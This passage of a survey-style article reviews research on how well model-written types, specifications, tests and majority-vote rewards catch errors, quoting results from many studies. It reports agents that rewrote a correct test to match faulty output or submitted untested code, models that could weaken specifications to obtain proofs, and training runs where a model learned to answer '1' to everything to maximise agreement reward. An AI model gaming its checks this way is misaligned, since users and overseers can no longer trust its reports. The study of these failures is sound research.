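The filter helped only modestly when the prover could work without the model's steps. The system's average accuracy was 90.3% with only the original premises, 91.0% with the steps that had passed the filter, and 88.8% with all the steps. Filtering mostly kept the model's bad steps from lowering accuracy.

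False alarms also matter more for some tasks than for others. Discarding a third of the correct runs may be acceptable for school problems, where it is easy to try again. On the tax questions, Feng and colleagues' system rejected 85% of solutions although 80% of the answers were right. A user who accepted only certified answers would have lost most of the correct ones.

The defence is weakest when the model can revise its work after seeing why it failed, because its label errors may no longer be random. Feng and colleagues tried this by returning the solver's objections to the model and asking for a new solution. On the logic puzzles, the share of solutions that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the accuracy of all answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. The accuracy of passing answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from 5.1 to 3.2. On the tax and biomedical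 questions, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points and overall accuracy rose by about one point.

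## Experiments in which a model writes types, tests and specifications for code

Researchers can run code and compare its behaviour with that of a reference version, so they can count some of the errors that a check missed. Models annotate code with types, formal specifications and tests. A test works as a very small specification, since it gives the expected output for one input.

### Searching for types until the checker accepts them

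A tool can use a type checker to choose labels as well as to test them. Pradel, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *TypeWriter*, trained a small neural network to predict types for Python functions. The network ranks several candidates for each missing label, and a search then tries combinations and uses the checker's error reports as a guide. One of their examples, slightly shortened here, looks up a colour:

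```
def find_match(color):
    for candidate in get_colors():
        if color == candidate:
            return color
    return None
```

The function `get_colors` returns a list of colour names, and the network's first prediction for it is correct. For `color`, the network ranks "whole number" first and "text" second. For the output of `find_match`, it ranks "text" first and "text or nothing" second.

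1. The search starts with the top candidates. The checker reports an error because the function can return `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, which isn't text.
2. The search changes the output to "text or nothing". The checker now reports that the function returns `color`, which still has the label "whole number".
3. The search changes `color` to "text", and the checker accepts.

The search reached the true labels because the false ones conflicted. If the network had also proposed "whole number or nothing" for the output, that label would have agreed with the false label on `color`. Python lets a program compare a number with text, and a checker that also allows this would have accepted both false labels.

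The tool ranks combinations by adding the number of missing labels to a penalty for each type error. The penalty for one error is larger than the score for leaving every label blank, so the search never returns a combination that adds errors to the code. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of missing labels. A file with seven missing labels and five candidates for each has 6⁷, or 279,936, combinations, because each label can also be left blank.

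Pradel and colleagues erased 346 type annotations from 50 files in Facebook's code and ran the search on those files. They counted how many of the new annotations the type checker accepted and how many matched the developers' originals.

| Candidates per label | Labels accepted | Same as developers' | Files fully labelled | Files same as developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 155 | 7 | 5 |
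| 3 | 213 | 169 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 248 | 188 | 22 | 11 |

With one candidate per label, 88% of the accepted labels matched. Increasing the number of candidates from one to five added 72 accepted labels but only 33 matches. Increasing it from three to five produced eight more fully labelled files, only one of which matched completely. All of these labels had passed the same check, so trying more candidates made a pass weaker evidence of a match.

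A tool's label can differ from the developer's and still be correct. Pradel and colleagues point out that a tool may label an output as a list where a developer wrote "list of texts". Both labels are true, but the developer's rules out more errors.

### Labels that rule nothing out

The vaguest label is `Any` in Python, or `any` in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. It makes the checker allow every operation on a value. Labelling everything `Any` removes the type information, and with it the conflicts a checker could find, much like labelling every quantity dimensionless in a unit check.

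A developer can't treat every `any` as an attempt to avoid the check, because sometimes no more specific label passes. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (Yee and Guha, 2023) gives the example of a function that returns `x + x`. A program calls it once with the number 1, which gives 2, and once with the text "a", which gives "aa". The checker rejects "number or text" as a label for `x`, which leaves `any`.

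Earlier experiments scored models by how many individual type annotations matched those written by developers, and the best results were around 60% to 75%. Yee and Guha asked whether the annotated code would pass the type checker as a whole. They used three models, all now old, to add types to 513 JavaScript packages. With the best model, 69% of files passed but only 21% of packages did, since one wrong annotation is enough to make a package fail. They also counted uninformative annotations and compared the predictions with human-written types, because a model could raise its pass rate by writing `any`.

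In *TypyBench*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the types from 50 Python projects and asked language models to restore them. One score measures how similar each restored type is to the developer's, and another counts the errors that a type checker reports across the project.

For simple types, similarity is the number of operations that two types share divided by the number that at least one of them supports. Whole numbers and decimals score 0.6, and whole numbers and text score 0.06. The score for two lists is the average of the similarity of their containers and the similarity of their contents. "List of whole numbers" and "list of texts" therefore score (1 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.53, even though a program that confuses them may crash.

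The best models reached an average similarity of 0.80, but most of them produced many conflicts. They were better at guessing plausible individual labels than at making labels consistent across a project, so the checker had plenty of real errors to find. The similarity score is still necessary because a model could improve its conflict score by replacing every conflicting label with `Any`.

### Choosing labels to reduce warnings

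A tool that searches for labels that pass the checker can hide an error even if it never uses `Any`. *A New Approach to Evaluating Nullability Inference Tools* (Karimipour, Arvan and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that add the label `@Nullable` to Java programs. A Java program usually crashes if it tries to use a null variable. The label marks a variable that may be null, so that a checker can warn about unsafe uses.

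One of the tools, Nullaway Annotator, picks the labels that leave the fewest warnings. Karimipour and colleagues describe a variable named `data` that is null until the program calls the function `lazyInit`. The correct label is `@Nullable`, but adding it increases the number of warnings because the checker can't verify that `lazyInit` has already run, so the tool leaves the label off. If a programmer forgot to call `lazyInit` somewhere, the checker would not report the mistake.

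The same rule works well in another of their examples, an Android app with a variable that is briefly null but that the system always fills before the app uses it. Leaving that variable unlabelled is right. The number of warnings alone can't distinguish the two cases. The original evaluation reported that the tool removed an average of 69.5% of warnings, but didn't examine whether the labels were good.

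Comparing a tool's labels with those of developers avoids this problem but has its own bias. Researchers usually erase the labels from a program that already passes a checker, then use the tool to restore them. Karimipour and colleagues compared nine Java projects before and after their developers adopted a null checker. Besides adding labels, the developers had made 286 changes to the code, including 81 new tests for null.

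These changes made the tools look better. There were ten before-and-after pairs, because one project had adopted two checkers at different times. After the researchers removed all the labels, the checker NullAway gave 347 warnings on the earlier versions and 317 on the later ones. With NullAway Annotator's labels added, 80 warnings (23%) remained on the earlier versions and 42 (13%) on the later ones. The other two tools also did better on average on the later versions.

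Erasing the labels doesn't restore the program to its state before the check, because developers often responded to warnings by repairing the code, and those repairs remain. Karimipour and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to Python, where checkers are usually less strict and may prompt fewer changes. The experiments by Pradel and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues both used erased labels, so their scores may overstate performance on code that nobody has checked.

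### A sorted list with nothing in it

A specification can describe what a function is supposed to do, which types rarely do. It usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, such as "the list isn't empty", and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. A verifier tries to prove that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition.

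Suppose a model writes a function to sort a list of numbers, with the postcondition "the output is ordered", meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition, because an empty list has no numbers out of order, so the verifier will prove it correct. The table shows which of four programs satisfy stronger postconditions, using the input 3, 1, 2, 1 as an example.

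| Program | Output | Ordered | Ordered and same length | Ordered and same numbers, each as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorts correctly | 1, 1, 2, 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| returns an empty list | nothing | pass | fail | fail |
| replaces every number with 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | pass | pass | fail |
| sorts but drops repeats | 1, 2, 3 | pass | fail | fail |

Only the last postcondition rules out all three faulty programs. If the model wrote the program that drops repeats and the verifier rejected it, the model could get a proof either by repairing the program or by deleting the clause about the numbers.

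*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanical test for weak postconditions. The verifier must prove both that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification allows no output except the one the code gives. One example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, with the postcondition that the output is at least a. If a is 1 and b is 5, the code returns 5, but the postcondition also allows 1, so the second proof fails and shows that the postcondition is too weak.

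The empty-list program would fail this test too, since "ordered" allows many other outputs. But a model could pass by changing the postcondition to "the output is empty", which describes the faulty program exactly. An equivalent specification contains as much information as the code, but it also contains the code's mistakes. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a model translate the specification back into ordinary language so that a user can confirm it. In their experiments, the language model Claude 4 did this check instead of a user.

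The test can also raise false alarms. If a sorted list contains the same number twice, a search function may reasonably return either position. A specification that allows both is correct, but it doesn't determine a single output.

### Checking code, description and specification against one another

A plain-language description of the task can expose a specification that is too weak. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that compares the code, its formal specification and a description in English. It makes six checks, two for each pair.

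One of the six checks is ordinary verification, in which the verifier built into the programming language Dafny tests whether the code obeys the specification. The other five are reconstructions, in which GPT-4 is given only one of the three parts and writes another from it, and the system compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes new code from the specification alone. If the specification requires only that the output be ordered, the new code will probably sort the list properly and so differ from a program that returns nothing.

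The comparisons differ in strength. For specifications, Dafny has to prove that the two are equivalent. For code, the system compares outputs on five inputs. For descriptions, it asks GPT-4 whether two texts mean the same thing, but Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information.

They tested the system on 60 short programs of textbook difficulty, which they had written and checked by hand. They also made four wrong versions of each program, 240 in total, all of which pass Dafny's verifier. The table shows how many the system rejected when it could try each check ten times and needed only one success.

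| What the researchers changed | Rejected by the best single check | Rejected by the six checks together |
|---|---|---|
| description | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| specification, made weaker | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| specification and description, both made weaker | 43 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| code and specification, changed to agree | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The system accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs (87%), or 45 (75%) when allowed one try per check. Most false alarms arose because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax while reconstructing a part. Zero false acceptances among 240 cases is a strong result, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level even if the cases were independent, and four versions of the same program aren't fully independent.

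In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the code and the specification from the description, so any errors were its own. It made 20 attempts for each of the 60 programs, and at least one attempt was correct for 41 of them. The system accepted a correct attempt for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one. This experiment is closer to self-annotation than the one with artificial errors, but the researchers still supplied the description.

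The table shows that when the researchers weakened the specification and the description together, each single check missed at least 17 of the 60 cases, and only the combination of checks caught them all. They left out the case in which all three parts change and still agree, because they considered it a correct solution to a different problem. That case can arise when a model misunderstands a request. Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a list and the model interprets this as the number furthest from zero. If the model writes the description, the specification and the code, the three can agree and pass all six checks.

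Sun and colleagues also ran the system on 50 programs that other researchers had translated into Dafny by hand. Of the 33 within its scope, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine were faulty. Five had descriptions that contradicted their preconditions, and the sixth had a postcondition that was too weak. People had written these annotations, so weak and false specifications don't come only from language models. Zeng and colleagues later reviewed the collection these programs came from and found errors or ambiguities in another 18% of its expert-written specifications.

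### Verified specifications that miss faults

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) measures the consistency and completeness of model-written specifications separately. In its benchmark, FormalBench, a model writes a specification for a given Java program. The specification is consistent if everything it states is true of the program, and complete if it states every property of the program. A verifier checks consistency. To estimate completeness, the researchers introduce small faults into the program and count how many faulty versions violate the specification.

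One program starts with a number `num` and adds 2 to it `t` times. A complete postcondition is that the result equals `num + 2*t`. The postcondition "the result is at least `num`" is also consistent with the program, but it would still hold if someone changed the 2 to a 3.

The benchmark contains 700 programs. The table shows five models' results with a plain request and with a prompt that explained the notation and gave two worked examples. "Faults caught" is the completeness score, which applies to specifications that the verifier accepted.

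| Model | Verified, plain request | Verified, with examples | Faults caught, plain request | Faults caught, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9% | 12.6% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 13.4% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 14.7% | 91.2% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 15.5% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 10.0% | 11.7% | 83.5% | 88.7% |

These models are old, and the low pass rates partly reflect their trouble with an unfamiliar notation. The comparison between columns will stay relevant longer than the rates themselves. The examples helped every model write more specifications that passed, but for four of the five models, the passing specifications caught fewer faults than those written without examples. The models may have written weaker statements, or they may have succeeded on harder programs, for which a complete specification is more difficult to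 write.

A specification can score around 0.8 for completeness and still omit something important, because random faults can be easy to catch. In a small test, human judges classified 20 specifications as complete or incomplete. The complete ones scored 0.91 on average and the incomplete ones 0.77.

Le-Cong and colleagues had checked that all 700 programs were correct, so an accurate description of what the code did also described what it was meant to do. For a faulty program, a specification that was consistent and complete by these definitions would fully describe the faulty behavior instead of the intended behavior.

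### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Formal mathematics has the same weakness. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means the same as the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five collections of problems used to test theorem-proving models.

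Some formal statements were too easy. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and the cases where its two sides are equal, but its Lean version included only the inequality. Another collection once contained a condition meant to make N the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. The definition in Lean always counted zero as a period, so the condition was impossible to meet, and a model could prove anything from it, as with the contradictory premises in Canoğlu and Qara's experiment.

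Other statements were false because of Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A translator who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something different.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for these hazards and ran them on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person would need to review, and the versions overlap, so the total isn't a count of distinct errors. For 398 findings, the computer could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a set of impossible conditions. Half of these were cases in one collection that relied on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

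The faults distort scores in both directions. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had certified defects and gave both versions to two models. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

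When asked to find mismatches in meaning in 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Such a model can direct experts to suspicious statements, but experts still have to decide which ones are wrong.

### Tests based on the code or on the request

If a model writes tests by reading the code, it may record the code's current behaviour as the expected result. Suppose a shop's program should give a discount on orders of $100 or more, but gives it only on orders above $100. A model that reads the program may write a test that expects no discount at exactly $100. The test passes, and it will fail if somebody fixes the program.

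Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, try to avoid this by having the model write tests from the task description, without seeing any code. For each test, the model writes the situation, then generates the expected output several times, and the system keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes several programs for the same task and reviews each one by prompting itself with questions about it.

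The system then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of tests it passes times the square root of the number of programs in it. The system takes a program from the top group as its reference and discards the tests that this program fails. Because the system relies on agreement instead of known correct answers, it can choose a wrong program. For example, nine programs that share a mistake and pass 10 tests score 30, while four correct programs that pass 14 tests score 28.

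The researchers evaluated this approach by running the tests on correct solutions that the system never saw. A test counts as valid if the correct solution passes it. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three, which come from the study.

| Benchmark and model | Valid before filtering | Valid after filtering | Valid tests kept | Invalid tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3 Coder | 76% | 91% | 91% | 29% |
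| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5 mini | 72% | 86% | 95% | 40% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 51% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| LBPP, Qwen3 Coder | 73% | 88% | 93% | 34% |
| LBPP, GPT-5 mini | 77% | 84% | 96% | 61% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 53% | 84% | 89% | 19% |

The filter made every set of tests more reliable, but 9% to 16% of the tests it kept were still invalid. For GPT-5 mini on LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems, the filter kept about three in five invalid tests, so being kept raised the odds that a test was valid by a factor of only about 1.6. For Gemma on BigCodeBench-Hard, the factor was almost 9.

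Gemma was the weakest model and wrote the most invalid tests, but the filter removed most of them. Its mistakes may have been more erratic, so the same mistake seldom appeared in both a program and its tests. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes but repeat them more consistently, as the research on correlated errors would suggest. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation.

The researchers also examined 100 invalid tests by hand. Of these, 28 required behaviour that nobody had requested, and another 15 got the function's logic wrong. For 12, the description was ambiguous or incomplete. Writing tests from the description removes the influence of faulty code, but the model can still misread the description, and it may do so again when it writes the program.

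A valid test can also be too weak to detect any faults. Taherkhani and colleagues therefore introduced small faults into the correct solutions, as in FormalBench. The filtered tests caught between 55% and 85% of these faults, depending on the model and the benchmark.

### Writing correct code and recognising faulty code

The most recent experiment uses current models and harder tasks. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The models wrote code for each task and, separately, tests for it. A test succeeded only if it accepted the correct reference code and rejected all the faulty versions the researchers had assigned to it.

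This scoring gives no credit to a test that accepts everything or rejects everything. The two skills turned out to be quite different.

| Model | Correct code | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Fable wrote the best code of the 15 models, but only half of its tests could tell correct code from faulty code. Luna wrote much worse code but much better tests. A developer therefore can't assume that the model best at a task is also best at checking it. The code and test scores measure different things, so a model with equal scores isn't necessarily equally good at both.

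These tests didn't have to check the model's own code. To study tests that do, Hamdi and colleagues let six models work as agents that could run code, write their own tests and make changes before submitting. The simpler of the two software set-ups they used, SimpleAgent, accepted a submission only if the last program the agent ran had ended without an error.

When an agent was satisfied with its work, there was a substantial chance that the work was wrong. The SimpleAgent runs produced 501 submissions, of which 146 (29%) were wrong. The other set-up, OpenHands, produced 425, of which 103 (24%) were wrong. Running code still helped in many cases. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 32.9% of its trials when it had to answer in one pass and 65.9% with SimpleAgent.

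Hamdi and colleagues then looked for the reasons in the records of all 249 wrong submissions. Three language models classified each case, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed, so the shares are approximate. One case can have several weaknesses.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | testing a solver only on a perfect cube, when it failed on distorted shapes |
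| reliance on general properties | 70.3% | treating a symmetric matrix as proof that the formulas were right |
| tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | misreading a material parameter in both |
| agent changed the test to fit the result | 12.0% | replacing a correct expected stress with one that matched the faulty output |
| agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | submitting an untested revision that produced an impossible negative value |
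| test too lenient to detect an error | 4.4% | allowing a margin larger than the expected movement |

The third and fourth rows are the clearest evidence of self-annotation going wrong. In the third, the model makes the same mistake in both the code and its annotation, as when it takes the stopwatch reading for a frequency. Kimi K3 did this in a task about metal that hardens as it deforms. Its own tests passed, but the code failed four of the researchers' five checks. In the fourth row, the test exposed a real discrepancy and the agent removed the evidence. Kimi K3 did this in a related task, and the unchanged code failed three of five checks.

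The first two weaknesses were much more common, though, and neither requires the code and the test to share a mistake. Like a unit check, a test of a general property such as symmetry can reveal certain errors, but many wrong formulas have the same property. Most of these agents would have needed tests that covered more situations and compared the results with correct numbers. This is one reason Hamdi and colleagues also tried assigning the tests to a different model.

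The fifth row concerns the certificate itself. SimpleAgent required a successful run but didn't check that the agent submitted the code it had just run. In 14 cases, the agent tested one version and submitted another.

### Which experiments counted false acceptances

A study can measure false acceptance only if it includes work the researchers know is wrong. Sun and colleagues did this most directly, using GPT-4's own failed attempts and 240 wrong cases built to pass the verifier. Taherkhani and colleagues used correct solutions to identify the invalid tests their filter had kept. Hamdi and colleagues measured how often tests accepted faulty code. Le-Cong and colleagues measured how many faults a verified specification would miss, but they never asked a model to specify a faulty program.

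The comparisons with developers' types are less conclusive, because an accepted type that differs from the developer's may still be correct. Hamdi and colleagues' figures for agents show what share of submitted work was wrong, but not how many wrong drafts the agents' tests had caught first, so they don't give the likelihood ratio of a pass.

Other results are only pass rates. They include the 21% of packages and 69% of files that passed in Yee and Guha's experiment, the 69.5% reduction in warnings from Nullaway Annotator, and the share of FormalBench specifications that the verifier accepted. Sun and colleagues also tried their system on 41 programs in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The system accepted 36, but all 41 were correct, so the trial measured only how often it rejected correct programs.

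## Training on labels a model has checked against itself

A filter accepts or rejects a model's work without changing the model. If developers also reward the model for every pass, training makes the model produce more of whatever passes. A kind of mistake that the filter would let through occasionally can then become the model's usual answer.

The standard method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. In mathematics, the rule usually compares each answer with an answer key. When there is no key, developers can use the model's agreement with itself.

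### The majority answer as the label

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their four-step version of this training test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers.

1. The model answers each question 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. The program takes 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
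4. The program adjusts the model, which then answers again and produces new labels.

In the problem about two discounted shirts, the correct answer is $36 and a common mistake gives $48. Suppose a model answers $48 in 60% of its samples and $36 in the rest, and a group of five samples contains three answers of $48 and two of $36. The majority answer, $48, becomes the label, so the three wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the two correct ones get 0, the opposite of what an answer key would give.

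*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how far one round of training can shift the model. One round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by at most k, so a majority answer with probability p rises to at most kp / (kp + 1 − p). k is larger when training penalizes changes to the model less. The table uses k = 2 and assumes that each round reaches this limit and that $48 wins each vote.

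| Rounds of training | Model answers $48 | Model answers $36 | Chance that $36 wins the next vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |

At the start, the correct answer has a fair chance of winning a vote by luck, and training would then make the model more likely to give that answer instead of a wrong one. After three rounds, the correct answer has almost no chance of winning this way.

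### Random and systematic errors

Voting corrects random errors but entrenches systematic ones, as researchers who code texts by hand define the terms. A systematic error has a lasting cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or an annotator's stable bias. A random error comes from a passing lapse, such as inattention. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this distinction in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, but in their own analysis they count errors specific to one model as random. The hand-coding definition is more useful for voting because a model's stable bias affects every sample, so more samples don't cancel it.

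If a problem has only one tempting wrong answer, the effect of a larger vote is easy to calculate.

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 65 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 5% |

The correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the errors are scattered. A model that is right 30% of the time and otherwise gives many different wrong answers will usually produce the right label.

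Scattered errors also limit the damage from a wrong label. If the five answers to the shirt problem are $48, $48, $36, $30 and $54, the label is still wrong, but $30 and $54 correctly get no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When they began training one model on a difficult competition, its answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of them. Only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were.

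The 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. When a problem's label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. A zero correctly given to another wrong answer discourages that mistake but doesn't indicate the solution.

### Gains on mathematics problems

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on two American school competitions (AIME and the easier AMC), a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy before and after training for four of their models, all now old.

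| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

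On MATH-500, the 7B model improved almost as much as when the researchers trained it on the true answers. Gains on the science questions were much smaller. This may be partly because those questions are multiple choice, so wrong answers can't vary as much.

The gains also shrank as problems got harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest and 17 on the hardest. But before training, it had scored lower on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%), and after training, its answers to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer cleanly.

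Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, first taught the same 1.5B model the answer format, so little of any later gain could come from learning it. They then chose 128 problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Training raised the accuracy of single answers from 35% to 48% but did not make the majority answers more accurate. A model that always repeated its initial majority answer would score 50% on these problems, so the gain is about what we would expect if training only made the model more consistent.

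Some of Zuo et al.'s models did improve beyond that limit. After training, the 1.5B model's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. One explanation is that training on one problem can help with another. He et al. trained a small model separately on each of six problems, rewarding confident answers, most of which were wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set.

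### A model that answers 1 to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority rewards for much longer runs in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in training with an answer key, and it peaked at roughly double its starting level.

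On DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. A model trained with an answer key kept improving over the same period.

If a model is rewarded when its samples agree, always answering 1 is an optimal strategy. Agreement is then equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Similarly, a reward for passing a unit check could teach a model to label every quantity dimensionless.

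Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse.

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a small sample with known answers (1% of DAPO) was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** The researchers took majority answers from the original model and kept them throughout training. This was much more stable and worked about as well as updating the labels. The model could no longer earn rewards by changing the labels, although any wrong labels stayed wrong.
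- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three passes through the data. Choosing the problems on which the model agreed with itself most often worked too, and needs no answer key.

Training on a very small set was also stable. With the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave a consistent answer to nearly every problem. The reward was then close to its maximum, which left little training signal to change the model further. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large set keeps supplying new problems, and that giving them all the same answer eventually becomes easier to learn than the mathematics.

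### What decides between gain and collapse

He et al. attribute both the early gains and the later collapse to sharpening, their term for training that amplifies whatever the model already prefers. They prove that if the majority answer stays the same and its share keeps growing, the model ends up giving that answer every time. The result is good if the model's first preference is usually right.

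In one test, a small model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Its main answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already had.

He et al. compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence in longer runs on DAPO, tuning the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one failed after about 1,000 steps. How the model failed depended on the easiest way to earn each reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

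The starting model also matters. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that every unsupervised method eventually collapsed, and that Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest reasoner tested, got worse from the start. Zuo and colleagues had improved a version of that model on small test sets, so training set size may also have mattered.

Developers can slow the collapse by rewarding rare answers. In Hwang and Hwang's method, an answer's bonus is a constant c times −ln(s), where s is its share of the group. Suppose seven of eight samples give the leading answer and one gives another. Each leading answer gets a reward of 1 for agreement plus a bonus of c × ln(8/7), while the rare one gets only a bonus of c × ln(8). The rare answer's bonus is larger by c × ln(7), or about 1.95c, so it gets a higher total reward if c is above 0.514. In their experiments, c = 0.45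 was too small and 0.6 was enough. These values apply if the program adds the bonus before rescaling the rewards within each group. A bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times as large.

| After 200 steps | No bonus | Bonus with c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where one answer had taken over | 66–79% | 0–2% |
| Single answers that were right | 48% | 37% |
| Problems with at least one right answer in 32 | 56% | 71% |

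The bonus kept correct answers available but did not make the model prefer them. Hwang and Hwang prove, for a simplified model, that a bonus that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so a wrong majority remains the majority. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 53% for the model trained without the bonus, 57% for the model trained with it, and 60% for the model without this training.

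Other methods make the label harder to manipulate. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes labels from a rephrased version of the question, or from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires a strong consensus before it rewards an answer, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely ones. Both address unstable or weak agreement, but a mistake the model makes in nearly every sample, however the question is worded, would still pass these checks.

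### Labels that predict one another

Majority voting handles each question separately. Internal coherence maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labels a whole set of statements as true or false together. It looks for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from the rest. The score of a set of labels is

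U = α × P − I.

The method computes P by hiding each label in turn, measuring the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. The term I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

One of Wen and colleagues' examples has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. The score favours the set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, because the model treats those labels as supporting each other. The set with every label reversed is just as logically consistent, and is less likely only because of the model's understanding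 of "harmless".

There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the method searches step by step.

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. It picks a statement and gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions this causes.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

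The contradiction test matters because a set of labels can be predictable without being informative. If every label is "true", each one is easy to guess from the rest. When the researchers removed the test on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the search almost always ended with every label "true".

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to train or prompt Llama models.

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
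|---|---|---|
| checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
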